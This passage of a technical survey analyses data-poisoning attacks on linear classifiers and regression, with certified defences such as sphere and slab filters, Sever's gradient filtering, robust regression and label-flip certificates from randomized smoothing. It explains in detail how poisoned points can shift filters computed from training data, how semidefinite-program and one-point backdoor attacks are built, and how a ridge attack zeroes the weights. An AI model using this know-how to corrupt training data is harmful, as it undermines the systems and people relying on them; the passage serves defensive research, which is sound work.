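Steinhardt and colleagues attribute the difference between images and text to the shape of the data. In MNIST-1-7, the class means are far apart compared with the size of the feasible set, the region that the filters leave open. IMDB has tens of thousands of words, many of which have little to do with whether a review is positive. These words enlarge the feasible set without moving the class means further apart.

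The sphere filter in the earlier example needed a radius of about 10 for 100 features. Adding irrelevant features of the same variance until there are 10,000 increases the required radius to about 100 but does not change the distance between the class means.

An irrelevant feature can raise the error only if it varies in the clean data. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) studies an attacker who adds one point along a direction in which every clean input is zero. A linear model poisoned this way makes the same predictions on clean inputs as the clean model, because the extra weight is always multiplied by zero. But suppose a model gives every clean point a score of +1 or −1 with the correct sign. If poisoning adds a weight of 0.5 to an irrelevant feature that is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, the scores contain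 noise with a standard deviation of 1.5, and about 25% of them have the wrong sign.

The slab filter limits movement along the line between the class means, so it should help most when those means are far apart. Results from Koh and colleagues fit this. With ε = 0.01 and no slab filter, their gradient-based attack reached 4% error on MNIST-1-7 and 8% on Dogfish. With the filter, the attack had no appreciable effect on MNIST-1-7 and reached 5% on Dogfish. On Enron, the filter lowered the error by a few percentage points, but the attack still reached 21% at ε = 0.03.

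### Measuring how vulnerable a dataset is

Suya and colleagues asked whether some datasets resist poisoning even without a filter, or whether the known attacks are too weak. They ran four leading attacks on linear SVMs and logistic regression with ε = 0.03. The poisoned points only had to satisfy the application's own limits, such as the range of pixel values. In most cases the attacks performed similarly on the same dataset, but their effect varied enormously between datasets.

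To explain the variation, they train a model on clean data and look at the scores ⟨w, x⟩ that its weights w produce. They define three quantities:

- Separability, Sep, is the distance between the average scores of the two classes.
- Standard deviation, SD, is the square root of the within-class variance of the scores, averaged over the classes in proportion to their size.
- Constraint size, Size, is the highest score minus the lowest score among all points the attacker may add.

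Doubling every weight and the threshold doubles Sep, SD and Size without changing any prediction. Suya and colleagues therefore compare datasets by the ratios Sep/SD and Sep/Size. Datasets with higher ratios should be harder to poison. The table gives their SVM results, including the error increase caused by the best of the four attacks.

| Dataset | Error without poison | Increase in percentage points | Sep/SD | Sep/Size |
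|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

Accuracy on clean data is a poor guide to vulnerability. Filtered Enron, which leaves out the 3% of emails closest to the clean model's decision boundary, has the lowest error without poison in the table but the largest increase in error under poisoning. Adult's error starts high and rises little.

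### What the theory predicts

The one-feature model of Suya and colleagues shows why Sep/Size matters. With class means of ±2, a standard deviation of 1 and ε = 0.03, the attacker must place points about 96 from zero to reverse the sign of the weight. Moving the class means to ±1 reduces this distance to about 53. In both cases, the reversal becomes possible once Sep/Size falls to about 0.02. Enron's ratio is below that value, and the digit datasets' ratios are far above it.

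The one-feature model is too simple to predict the size of the damage, though. If the attacker can't reverse the weight in the first example, 3% poison raises the error only from 2.28% to 2.36%. On the real digit datasets, the error rose by at least 2.4 percentage points, probably because an attacker can tilt a model with hundreds of weights without reversing it.

For general data, the upper limit of Suya and colleagues depends on Size. With the hinge loss, and provided that the attacker can place points on both sides of the clean model's decision boundary, it is

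worst error ≤ (loss of the clean model on clean data) + ε(1 + Size).

This limit is too loose to certify the datasets in the table. Suppose the average scores for MNIST 6–9 are +1 and −1, so that Sep is 2. A ratio of 0.24 then makes Size about 8.3, and the limit's second term alone is 0.03 × 9.3 = 0.28, whereas the best attack produced an error of 3%. On Enron, the same assumption gives a Size of about 200 and a limit above 6, although an error rate can never exceed 1. The theorem supports measuring Sep, SD and Size, but the low vulnerability of the digit datasets without a filter has been observed only against known attacks.

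### How well the ratios hold up

The ratios clearly separate Enron from the other datasets, but order the rest less reliably. Dogfish has a higher Sep/SD than MNIST 4–9, yet its error rises more, which fits its lower Sep/Size. With logistic regression, Adult has a lower Sep/SD than Dogfish (4.62 against 5.03), yet its error rises by only 2.5 points, compared with 6.8 for Dogfish. The evidence is also limited because there are only seven datasets, and two of them are versions of Enron and three are pairs of digits.

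Because of Adult, Suya and colleagues computed the ratios in the table only from test points that the clean model classified correctly. When they used all test points, Adult's ratios matched its final error but not the increase caused by poisoning. The choice made little difference for the other datasets.

They also tested a defence that changes one of the quantities. Adding sphere and slab filters to Enron raised Sep/Size from 0.01 to 0.11 and left Sep/SD at about 1.18. The best attack then raised the error from 3.2% to 28.8%, compared with 2.9% to 34.8% without the filters. With the filters, Enron's Sep/Size was close to that of MNIST 4–9, but its error still rose by 25.6 points, about four times as much as the error on MNIST 4–9. Limiting where the attacker can place points evidently gives little protection to a dataset whose classes overlap this much.

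Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, using features from several neural networks. The attacker had to keep each feature within the range found in the clean data. Features from networks that were deeper or trained for longer had higher Sep/SD and Sep/Size, and poisoning did less damage to the classifiers that used them. The correlation between the increase in error and each ratio was −0.98. The result was similar when the networks' training data contained no trucks or ships. This is encouraging for linear layers on frozen features, provided that nobody has poisoned the network that produces them. But because both ratios rose together, we can't tell from this experiment which of them mattered, and Suya and colleagues claim only a correlation.

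These ratios describe average error over a whole dataset. Suya and colleagues expect the success of an attack on a single input to depend also on where that input lies relative to the clean decision boundary. Gupta and colleagues count the label flips needed to change the prediction for each test point. They prove that finding this number is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Their method therefore computes lower and upper bounds on it.

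## What happens when the filter is computed from poisoned data?

The certified errors of 7% and 10% for the image datasets assume an oracle filter. If the defender estimates the class means from the training data instead, an attacker can change the filter as well as the model. Steinhardt and colleagues found that this greatly weakens the defence when there is a lot of poison. At ε = 0.3, an attack on the estimated filter raised the test error on MNIST-1-7 from 1% to 40%.

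### How poisoned points move the filter

Suppose the class means lie at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), each class holds half of the clean points, the sphere filter has radius 5 and the slab filter has threshold 6. An attacker with ε = 0.3 places every poisoned point at (−4, 5) with label +1. Either oracle filter would discard these points. They lie 7.8 units from the true mean of their class, which is outside the sphere. Measured along the line between the means, they lie 6 units from that mean, and the slab allows only 1.5.

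The result changes if the defender computes the means from the poisoned data. The poisoned points make up 0.3/0.8 = 37.5% of the class labelled +1, so its estimated mean moves to

0.625 × (2, 0) + 0.375 × (−4, 5) = (−0.25, 1.875).

The poisoned points are now only 4.9 units from the mean of their class, so they pass the sphere filter. The line between the means has turned by 47 degrees, from the direction (4, 0) to (1.75, 1.875), and the slab has turned with it. For the poisoned points, the slab formula now gives |(−3.75)(1.75) + (3.125)(1.875)| ≈ 0.7, far below the threshold of 6, so they pass the slab filter too.

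If all clean points lie exactly at their class means, the smallest weights with zero hinge loss are (0.5, 0) on the clean data and (0.5, 0.6) on the poisoned data. The second feature is unrelated to the class, so its weight only adds noise. If test points vary around their class means with a standard deviation of 1 in each feature, the poisoning raises the test error from 2.3% to 10%.

The sphere filter limits how far an attacker can move the estimated mean. Let w be the poisoned share of a class. The estimated mean is a mixture of the clean mean and the average poisoned point, so the average poisoned point is (1 − w) times as far from the estimated mean as from the clean mean. If every poisoned point passes a sphere filter of radius r, their average lies at most r/(1 − w) from the clean mean, and the estimated mean has moved by at most wr/(1 − w). Each poisoned point is within r of the estimated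 mean, so it lies at most r + wr/(1 − w) = r/(1 − w) from the clean mean. For classes of equal size, this limit is 6% larger than r at ε = 0.03 and 60% larger at ε = 0.3.

The slab can turn much more easily, especially when there are many features. In the earlier example with 100 features of variance 1, the sphere needed a radius of about 10, so 3% poison can move a class mean by up to 0.6. If the means are 4 apart, this turns the slab by at most about 9 degrees. With 10,000 such features, the radius is about 100 and the mean can move by up to 6, which is more than the distance between the means, so the attacker can turn the slab by nearly 90 degrees.

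### A bound over distributions of poison

When the filter is fixed and the weights θ are given, the worst attack repeats a single point. This no longer holds when the filter depends on the data, because the position of each poisoned point affects whether the others pass. The attacker has to choose all the points together. To make this choice easier to compute, Steinhardt and colleagues replace the set of εn points with a probability distribution π, which may put any fraction of the poison at any location. Write F(π) for the feasible set that results when the attacker adds poison distributed as π. The new bound is

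Ũ(θ) = (1/n) L(θ; C) + ε · max over π inside F(π) of the average of ℓ(θ; x, y) under π.

As with a fixed filter, M cannot exceed Ũ(θ) for any θ, and Ũ is convex in θ. However, there may no longer be an attack that comes close to the bound. The convergence proof for a fixed filter combines the worst points from all rounds into one attack, which works because each point passes the filter regardless of the others.

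When the filter uses a mean estimated from poisoned data, two attacks that each pass can fail when combined. Take a sphere filter of radius 5 and a class that is 37.5% poison. If all the poison lies 8 units to the right of the clean mean, the estimated mean moves 3 units to the right, so the poison is exactly 5 units away and passes. The same is true if it all lies 8 units to the left. But if half the poison goes to each side, the estimated mean stays at the clean mean, and the filter discards all the poison because it is 8 units away. The set of attacks that pass is therefore not convex, so the duality argument fails. Steinhardt and colleagues instead draw εn points from the distribution found in each round and keep the most harmful of the resulting attacks. The gap between this attack and the bound is not guaranteed to close as the dataset grows.

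Ũ also leaves out some attacks. It requires every poisoned point to pass the filter, but points that the filter discards still help to move the means. An attacker could therefore add some points that will be discarded so that others pass. Koh and colleagues mention another possibility that their analysis ignores, in which the poison causes the filter to discard especially useful clean points.

### Four attack points and seven vectors

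For a two-class SVM with sphere and slab filters, Steinhardt and colleagues turn the maximisation over π into a small problem that a computer can solve.

An attack needs at most four locations for its poisoned points, two per class. Suppose it uses two points of the same class, both with positive hinge loss. Merging them at their weighted average leaves the class mean unchanged, so the filter stays the same. The merged point passes the filter because, for fixed means, the feasible region of each class is convex. The total loss is also unchanged, because the hinge loss is linear wherever it is positive. By the same argument, the attacker can merge any two zero-loss points of the same class. Each class then has at most one location with positive loss and one with zero loss. A zero-loss point adds nothing to the objective directly, but it can move the class mean so that the positive-loss point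 passes the filter.

The next step removes the dependence on the number of features. If the share of poison at each location is fixed, each estimated mean is a known mixture of a clean mean and two attack points. The squared distance in the sphere filter expands into inner products:

‖x − μ̂‖² = ⟨x, x⟩ − 2⟨x, μ̂⟩ + ⟨μ̂, μ̂⟩.

The slab formula and the hinge loss also involve only inner products, so the whole problem depends on the inner products of seven vectors: the four attack points, the two clean class means and θ. These form a symmetric 7 × 7 table G with 28 distinct entries. The six that involve only the clean means and θ are already known, and the solver chooses the other 22.

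Every constraint is linear in the entries of G. G must also be positive semidefinite, which is the condition for its entries to be the inner products of real vectors. Maximising a linear objective under these constraints is a semidefinite program, and standard solvers find its global maximum. The program is the same size for the 784 pixels of MNIST-1-7 as for the 2,048 features of Dogfish.

Once the solver has found G, the attacker can rebuild the attack points. Each point splits into a linear combination of μ₊, μ₋ and θ, and a part perpendicular to all three. The inner products with these known vectors determine the first part. The remaining entries of G determine the lengths of the perpendicular parts and the angles between them, but not their directions, so the attacker can use any four mutually perpendicular directions that are also perpendicular to the known vectors.

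The four shares of poison are still unknown. They add up to 1, so three of them can vary freely. If the solver had to choose both the shares and the inner products, the problem would be non-linear because it multiplies them together. Steinhardt and colleagues instead draw the shares at random many times, solve the program for each draw and keep the highest loss. The true maximum may lie between the draws, so the computed value can be lower than Ũ(θ), in which case it is not a guaranteed upper bound. In their attack at ε = 0.3, almost all the poison is at one location. If the draws are uniform, one of the four shares exceeds 97% only about once in 9,000 draws. A strict guarantee would need a proven limit on how much the loss could rise between the sampled shares.

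### Results at high and low budgets

This caveat does not apply to the attacks, because Steinhardt and colleagues trained models on the poisoned data and measured the damage. These are the test results at ε = 0.3.

| Dataset | Error without poison | Error with poison | Hinge loss without poison | Hinge loss with poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 1% | 40% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Dogfish | 1% | 22% | 0.05 | 0.59 |

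On MNIST-1-7, the attack puts most of its points far beyond the mean of the opposite class, as in the two-feature example. The resulting hinge loss is more than ten times the loss from the strongest attack against the oracle filter.

The result is much better with little poison. For ε up to 0.05, the computed bound on the training loss for MNIST-1-7 is at most 0.12, and Steinhardt and colleagues describe the dataset as safe at these budgets. They report similar results for Dogfish. But 0.12 is higher than the oracle bound at six times the budget, and it depends on the randomly drawn shares.

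A search that improves an attack step by step can miss most of this damage. Koh and colleagues attacked MNIST-1-7 at ε = 0.3 by gradient ascent. Their attack raised the error by 1.1 percentage points when they computed the feasible set once from clean data, and by 7.5 points when they updated it as the poison moved. The semidefinite program had found an attack that raised the error by 39 points. Koh and colleagues were mainly interested in smaller budgets. They suggest that their step sizes or starting points were poor, or that gradient methods are badly suited to large amounts of poison.

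### Five filters and three kinds of attack

Sphere and slab filters are two of several ways to detect outliers. Koh and colleagues tested five filters, fitting each to the combined clean and poisoned data and setting it to remove 5% of each class.

| Filter | Points it discards |
|---|---|
| L2 (the sphere filter) | those far from their class mean |
| Slab | those far from their class mean along the line between the means |
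| Loss | those with a high loss under a model trained on all the data |
| SVD | those that lie mostly outside the main directions in which the data varies |
| k-NN | those far from their fifth-nearest neighbour |

The loss, SVD and k-NN filters can overfit a small group of points. If an attacker puts many poisoned points in nearly the same place, each has close neighbours, the main directions of the data are more likely to capture the group, and fitting the group lowers the model's training loss more. The L2 and slab filters depend mainly on class means, which a small cluster hardly moves. To evade them, the attacker adds their limits as constraints when searching for harmful points.

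Koh and colleagues searched for poisoned points in three ways. The influence attack estimates how moving a poisoned point would change the trained model, and moves the points in the direction that raises the test loss. The KKT attack starts with harmful target weights, then looks for points that would make those weights the best fit to the poisoned dataset. The min-max attack extends Algorithm 1 by allowing only points that the target weights fit well. Koh and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it raised the error substantially whichever filter the defender used, so the errors below are the lowest across the filters. The budget is ε = 0.03.

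| Attack | Enron error (2.9% without poison) | IMDB error (11.9% without poison) | Time to reach 17% error on Enron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 18.3% | too slow to run | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27.8% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes |

The target weights matter most against the loss filter. Without them, the min-max attack reached only 10% error on Enron, because its points had a high loss under the poisoned model and the filter removed them. Unlike the other filters, the loss filter also became much more effective when the attacker was wrong about how the defender trained the model, for instance when the defender used logistic loss instead of hinge loss.

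On Enron with the L2 filter, stronger regularisation generally made the attacks more harmful, even though it limits the size of the weights and so reduces the effect of any one point. A heavily regularised model cannot fit both the clean data and the poison well, so it fits the clean data worse.

### Using an oracle certificate for a real filter

At ε = 0.3, a defender cannot use an oracle certificate to judge a filter computed from the training data. To rely on the certificate, the defender has to build the filter from trusted data.

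At ε = 0.03, the poisoned data shifts the filter much less. The attacks in the last table used a feasible set computed once from clean data, and they still worked when the defender fitted the filters to the poisoned data. Updating the feasible set during the influence attack raised the Enron error by only a few percentage points. Most of the damage on the text datasets therefore comes from points that even an oracle filter would accept.

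For the sphere filter alone, the distance limit above lets the defender correct the oracle bound by computing it with radius r/(1 − w) instead of r. The corrected bound covers every attack whose points all pass the filter computed from poisoned data, although it still relies on the other approximations behind the oracle bound. A similar correction for the slab would have to allow for every direction in which the attacker could turn it, so it would be of little use when there are many irrelevant features.

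Koh and colleagues doubt that better outlier detectors would solve the problem. Even a perfect model of the clean data cannot always stop an attacker from shifting the data's averages, because poisoned points can look normal individually yet all lie in the same direction. They see more promise in changing the loss. If a learner could minimise the number of training errors, an attacker controlling a fraction ε of the combined data could add at most ε/(1 − ε) to the error on the clean training points, or about 3.1 percentage points for ε = 0.03. A convex loss such as the hinge loss has no upper limit, so a few poisoned points can outweigh many clean ones. However, minimising the number of errors directly is computationally hard in general.

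### Resilience and stability

Another approach uses robust statistics, the study of estimation from partly corrupted data, to look for groups of points that have too much influence together, even if none of them is unusual alone.

Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant introduced the central idea, resilience, in 2018. A set of points is (τ, ε)-resilient if removing any fraction ε of them moves the mean by at most τ. Suppose a dataset contains 90 clean points and 10 poisoned ones, and that removing any 10 of the clean points moves their mean by at most τ. The defender doesn't know which points are clean, but can look for any 90 points with the same property and use their mean as the estimate. These share at least 80 points with the clean set. The mean of the shared points is within τ of both sets' means, so the estimate is within 2τ of the clean mean.

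Limited variance guarantees resilience. If the variance is at most σ² in every direction, removing a fraction ε of the points moves the mean by at most σ√(ε/(1 − ε)), which is 0.18 for σ = 1 and ε = 0.03. This limit does not depend on the number of features. With a sphere filter, by contrast, 3% poison could move a class mean by 6 when there were 10,000 features. Stability is a stricter condition that also requires the variance in every direction to stay nearly the same when any small fraction of points is removed.

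Checking every subset would take far too long, but if all the poison lies in the same direction, a defender can find it easily by looking for the direction with the highest variance. In the example with 10,000 features, 3% poison has to lie about 71 units from the clean mean to move a mean by 4. Clean points lie about 100 units away, so distance alone doesn't distinguish the poison from them. But the clean points are spread across all directions, while the poison raises the variance in its one direction from 1 to about 270.

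### How Sever filters on gradients

*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to the gradients of a trained model. The gradient of a point's loss shows how that point changes the weights during training. Without regularisation or a limit on the weights, training stops when the average gradient is zero, so poisoned points can affect the result only by changing this average. The algorithm works as follows.

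1. Train the model on the current dataset in the usual way.
2. Compute the gradient of each point's loss at the trained weights, and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which these gradients vary most, using a singular value decomposition.
4. Give each point a score equal to the square of its gradient's component in that direction.
5. If the total score is above a threshold, remove points with high scores and return to step 1. Otherwise stop.

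In the regression example with ten clean points at (1, 1) and one poisoned point at (1, 111), least squares gives a slope of 11. The gradient of half the squared loss is x(θx − y), which is 10 for each clean point and −100 for the poisoned one. The gradients sum to zero over the eleven points because least squares minimises the total loss. The scores are the squares of these gradients, 100 for each clean point and 10,000 for the poisoned one. The algorithm removes the highest-scoring point, and the slope returns to 1.

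The version with a proof chooses its cut-off at random between zero and the highest score, so each point's chance of removal is proportional to its score. When the total score is much higher than clean data could produce, poisoned points account for most of it, so the algorithm tends to remove more poisoned points than clean ones.

The theorem allows an attacker to inspect the data and replace any εn of the n points, which is a stronger power than adding points. It requires a set of at least (1 − ε)n good points that satisfies two conditions for all permitted weights:

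- the variance of the good points' gradients is at most σ² in every direction;
- the average gradient of the good points differs from the true average gradient by at most σ√ε.

With probability at least 9/10, Sever then returns weights at which small changes can lower the true expected loss at a rate of at most γ + O(σ√ε), where γ measures the underlying learner's error in minimising its training loss. If the true loss is convex and the permitted weights lie within a ball of radius r, the expected loss is within O((σ√ε + γ)r) of the best possible. Neither bound grows with the number of features.

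The guarantee for the hinge loss is weaker. It requires that the features have limited variance and that not too many points lie close to any one hyperplane. With d features and a poisoned fraction ε, about d/ε points are then enough to come within roughly ε^(1/4) of the lowest expected loss, ignoring constants and logarithms. At this rate, halving the excess loss requires cutting the poisoned fraction by a factor of 16.

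### Experiments on spam and drug design

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever on an SVM that classifies the Enron emails and a ridge regression that predicts how strongly compounds act on a protein. They compared it with using no defence and with five other defences, including filters based on distance, loss and gradient size.

| Task | Poison | Error without poison | Error with Sever | Error with the other methods |
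|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron spam | 1% | 3% | 7.3% | 13.4% to 20.5% |
| Drug design (mean squared error) | 10% | 1.23 | 1.42 | 1.51 to 2.33 |

The spam attacks used the methods of Koh and colleagues, and the 7.3% is Sever's worst result over all the attack settings tried. At 3% poison, its error rose to 13.5%. Some poisoned points had zero hinge loss under the first trained model, so their gradients were zero and Sever could not detect them. After Sever removed other poisoned points, the retrained model misclassified the hidden ones and their scores became high. A third round of filtering reduced the error to at most 7.4% for the six attacks that had caused the problem.

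Diakonikolas and colleagues designed their own attack on ridge regression. The added points contribute −Xᵀy, which cancels the Xᵀy in the ridge formula and makes all the weights zero. In the experiments, they adjusted this attack to get past the filters other than Sever. Several of those filters did worse than no defence because they removed mostly clean points. Sever's error stayed small even when the researchers tuned the attack against it.

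These tests do not certify Sever's error on either dataset. The experiments used a simpler version that removes a fixed share of points in each round, while the theorem covers the version with a random cut-off. The share removed depended on ε, which a real defender would have to guess, and the regularisation was tuned on clean data. Koh and colleagues suggested testing Sever further by attacking it directly.

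### A rate is not a number for a dataset

The theorem for Sever applies to any dataset that meets its conditions, including one that is already poisoned, and needs no clean copy. But it gives only a rate, O(σ√ε), with an unspecified constant, so a defender with 4,137 emails cannot use it to show that the error is below 10%. Its conditions must hold for all permitted weights, and they concern the good points, which the defender cannot identify.

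The guarantee can also require an unrealistic amount of data. For least squares, Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that the weights are within O(√ε) of the true ones if the dataset has on the order of d⁵/ε² points. The drug dataset has 410 features, so at ε = 0.1 this formula gives about 10¹⁵ points if the hidden constant is 1, but the training set had only 3,084. Sever still worked well on this dataset, though the theorem does not explain why.

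Steinhardt and colleagues contrast their results with guarantees from robust statistics. Their oracle method gives a numerical bound for one dataset and an ordinary SVM, under assumptions about the filter and the sampling error. The guarantees from robust statistics hold for whole families of distributions, but they mostly apply to specially designed algorithms and show how the error grows with ε rather than how large it is.

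### Newer results for linear models

*Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2024) improves these rates for linear classifiers when an attacker controls both the features and the labels of some training points. Its algorithm discards very long feature vectors, gives each remaining point a weight between 0 and 1 so that no direction has too much variance, and then minimises the weighted hinge loss. It tolerates a constant share of poison, which does not have to shrink as the learner aims for a lower error.

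The weights depend only on the features, so the filter keeps points with ordinary features and false labels. *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2025), which adapts the method to classifiers that use few features, explains why these points do limited harm. The proof assumes clean points are dense enough in certain slab-shaped regions. Limiting the weighted variance limits the poisoned points' combined gradient, and the clean points in each region keep enough weight to outweigh it.

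A common approach in regression is to replace the squared loss with one that grows more slowly, such as the Huber loss, which is squared for small errors and linear for large ones. *RobustLDS* (2026) cites a result that Huber regression on stable data has an error of about √(d/m) + √ε, where m is the number of points. Hammouda and Ndaoud (2024), in *Robust Regression under Adversarial Contamination*, argue that large outliers still bias convex methods of this kind. They use the Welsch loss, which levels off so that a very distant point has almost no influence. Koh and colleagues had proposed this sort of bounded loss for classification, but warned that an attacker might trap the learner in a bad local minimum. For linear regression, Hammouda and Ndaoud prove that their algorithm reaches a region where the loss is convex and finds the right solution there.

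*On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (Adil, Błasiok and colleagues, 2026) reduces the amount of data a fast algorithm needs. It assumes normally distributed features with unknown correlations. In the table, σ is the standard deviation of the label noise, and κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance of the features over all directions.

| Method | Points needed | Prediction error | Limit on poison |
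|---|---|---|---|
| Slower methods | d²/ε² | σε log(1/ε) | a small constant |
| Earlier fast method | d²/ε³ + d/ε⁴ | σ√(εκ) | about 1/κ |
| Adil and colleagues | d/ε⁴ | σ√(εκ) | about 1/κ |

For 1,000 features and ε = 0.01, the formulas give 10¹⁰ points for the slower methods, about 10¹² for the earlier fast method and 10¹¹ for the new one. Constants and logarithmic factors would change these figures, but the new method needs fewer points than the slower methods only when the number of features, d, is larger than about 1/ε², which is 10,000 here.

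Adil and colleagues give evidence that fast methods cannot do much better with so little data. They consider algorithms that use the data only through estimated averages, as many learning methods do. To get an error substantially below σ√(εκ), such an algorithm would need either exponentially many averages or at least one so precise that estimating it takes about d² points. A further result suggests that the limit on the share of poison may be unavoidable for efficient algorithms when data is scarce. Strongly correlated features can make κ very large. If κ is 1,000, the fast methods have no guarantee once the share of poison is much above 0.1%.

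## How many flipped labels can one prediction provably survive?

Rosenfeld and colleagues derive their pointwise certificate by adding random noise to the training labels and taking a majority vote. The certificate gives a number r of label flips that a prediction is certain to survive.

### From noisy images to noisy labels

Researchers first used randomized smoothing to protect classifiers against small changes to their test inputs. The classifier labels many copies of an image, each with random noise added to its pixels, and the most common label wins. A small change to the image barely changes the collection of noisy copies, so a label that wins by a wide margin still wins. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that a label with a share p of the vote keeps winning after any change shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the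 normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, that length is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

Rosenfeld (2020), in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, explains that this theory applies to any function whose input can carry noise, not only to trained classifiers. Training and prediction together form such a function. If the features and the test point are fixed, its input is the list of training labels and its output is the predicted class of the test point.

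The noise now flips each label independently with probability q < 1/2. Each possible noisy label set gives a trained model, whose prediction counts as a vote weighted by the probability of that set. Let p be the winning class's share of the vote. An attacker who changes some of the original labels shifts the probabilities of the noisy label sets, and the certificate bounds how much this can change the vote.

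### How far a flip shifts the vote

Let μ be the distribution of noisy labels generated from the given labels, and ρ the distribution generated from a label set that differs from the given one in r places. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(ρ‖μ) measures how easily data from ρ can be told apart from data from μ. It is the average of ln(ρ/μ) under ρ.

Because the noise is independent, the divergence is a sum over the labels. Labels on which the two sets agree contribute nothing. At a label where they differ, ρ gives probability 1 − q to the value that μ gives probability q, and the reverse for the other value. The contribution is

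(1 − q) log((1 − q)/q) + q log(q/(1 − q)) = (1 − 2q) log((1 − q)/q),

so r differences give

KL(ρ‖μ) = r(1 − 2q) log((1 − q)/q).

For q = 0.3, each flip adds 0.4 × 0.847 ≈ 0.339.

The remaining step is to find how much divergence it takes to overturn a vote. Suppose an observer learns only whether the model trained on a noisy label set votes for the current winner. Under μ this happens with probability p. To overturn the result, the attacker must bring the probability under ρ down to 1/2 or less. Throwing away information can never increase the divergence, so KL(ρ‖μ) must be at least the divergence between a fair coin and a coin with probability p:

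½ log(½/p) + ½ log(½/(1 − p)) = −½ log(4p(1 − p)).

As long as the attack's divergence is smaller than this, the vote cannot change. Solving for the number of flips gives the certificate:

r = log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) log(q/(1 − q))), rounded down.

Both logarithms are negative, so r is positive. The coin comparison is a special case of a theorem that Dvijotham and colleagues published in 2020. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, restate it as a convex program. The program minimises the winner's lead over all vote shares within a given divergence of the original ones, and certifies the prediction if the minimum is not negative.

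### Why sampling cannot certify many flips

For q = 0.3, the formula's denominator is about −0.678, so a vote share of 0.99 certifies 4 flips and a share of 1 − 10⁻⁶ certifies 18. To certify 500 flips, the losing share 1 − p must be near 10⁻¹⁴⁸.

For most models, the only way to estimate p is to draw noisy label sets at random, train a model on each and count the votes. Rosenfeld points out that a useful bound needs thousands of samples, each requiring a new classifier trained from scratch. Even if training were instant, sampling could not show that the losing share is tiny. If all N sampled models agree, one can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that 1 − p is below about 6.9/N. Rose and Oprea train 10,000 models in their handwritten digit experiments. With the formula above, that many models would certify at most 8 flips, and a million would certify 15. Each tenfold increase adds only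 3.4 flips, so certifying 500 would take more than 10¹⁴⁸ models, and the result would still have a 0.1% chance of being false.

### A bound without samples

Least squares needs no sampling because a ridge prediction is a weighted sum of the labels, αᵀy, with weights that depend only on the features. The noisy score S = αᵀy′ is therefore a sum of independent random terms, one for each noisy label yᵢ′. The model votes for class 1 when S is at least 1/2, so an upper bound on the probability that S is at most 1/2 also bounds the share of votes for class 0.

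The Chernoff bound provides one. For any t > 0, S ≤ 1/2 means the same as e^(−tS) ≥ e^(−t/2). A positive quantity exceeds a given level with probability at most its average divided by that level, so

P(S ≤ 1/2) ≤ e^(t/2) × the average of e^(−tS).

By independence, the average on the right is a product with one factor per training label:

- q + (1 − q)e^(−tαᵢ) if the given label is 1;
- (1 − q) + q e^(−tαᵢ) if the given label is 0.

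Every t gives a valid bound, and the defender wants the lowest. The logarithm of the bound is a convex function of t, so Newton's method finds the minimum in a few steps. Negative values of t give the corresponding bound on the share voting for class 1.

Suppose 1,000 training points all have a single feature equal to 1, and 900 of them have label 1. With λ = 0 and a test point x = 1, every αᵢ is 0.001 and the score is the average label, 0.9. Under noise with q = 0.3, the expected number of 1s is 900 × 0.7 + 100 × 0.3 = 660, with a variance of 210. Writing s for t/1000, the bound is

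e^(500s) × (0.3 + 0.7e^(−s))⁹⁰⁰ × (0.7 + 0.3e^(−s))¹⁰⁰.

Newton's method starts at s = 0, where the slope of the logarithm is 500 − 660 = −160 and its curvature is 210. The first step gives s = 160/210 ≈ 0.762 and the second gives 0.703, where the method converges. The bound there is about 1.2 × 10⁻²⁵, a share too small to establish by sampling, and it certifies 82 flips.

Rosenfeld and colleagues combine these steps in their Algorithm 1. Its inputs are the features, the labels, the noise level q and the ridge penalty λ.

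1. Compute the matrix M = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ once.
2. For each test point x, compute the weights α = Mx.
3. Use Newton's method to find the t\* that gives the lowest Chernoff bound B, allowing either sign.
4. Predict class 1 if t\* ≥ 0, and class 0 otherwise.
5. Set p\* to 1 − B or 1/2, whichever is larger, and report the r that the formula gives for p\*.

The noise exists only in the analysis, since the algorithm draws no random numbers. Because p\* is never above the true share p, the guarantee holds with certainty. If Newton's method stops early, the bound is higher than necessary but still valid. The extra computation per prediction grows in proportion to the number of training points.

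The algorithm's prediction can differ from the majority vote when B is not below 1/2, in which case the algorithm certifies zero flips. At t = 0, the slope of the log bound is 1/2 minus the average noisy score, so t\* is positive exactly when that average is above 1/2. Under the noise, a label of 1 averages 1 − q and a label of 0 averages q, so the prediction is the one ridge regression would make if trained on these softened labels.

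If the algorithm certifies r flips on poisoned labels, the majority vote on the clean labels must be the same. The algorithm's output must also be the same, though this doesn't follow from the vote alone. By the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, a standard result about divergences, an attack that moves the average noisy score across 1/2 needs a divergence of at least −log B. An attack of r certified flips has at most half of that.

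### A tighter count

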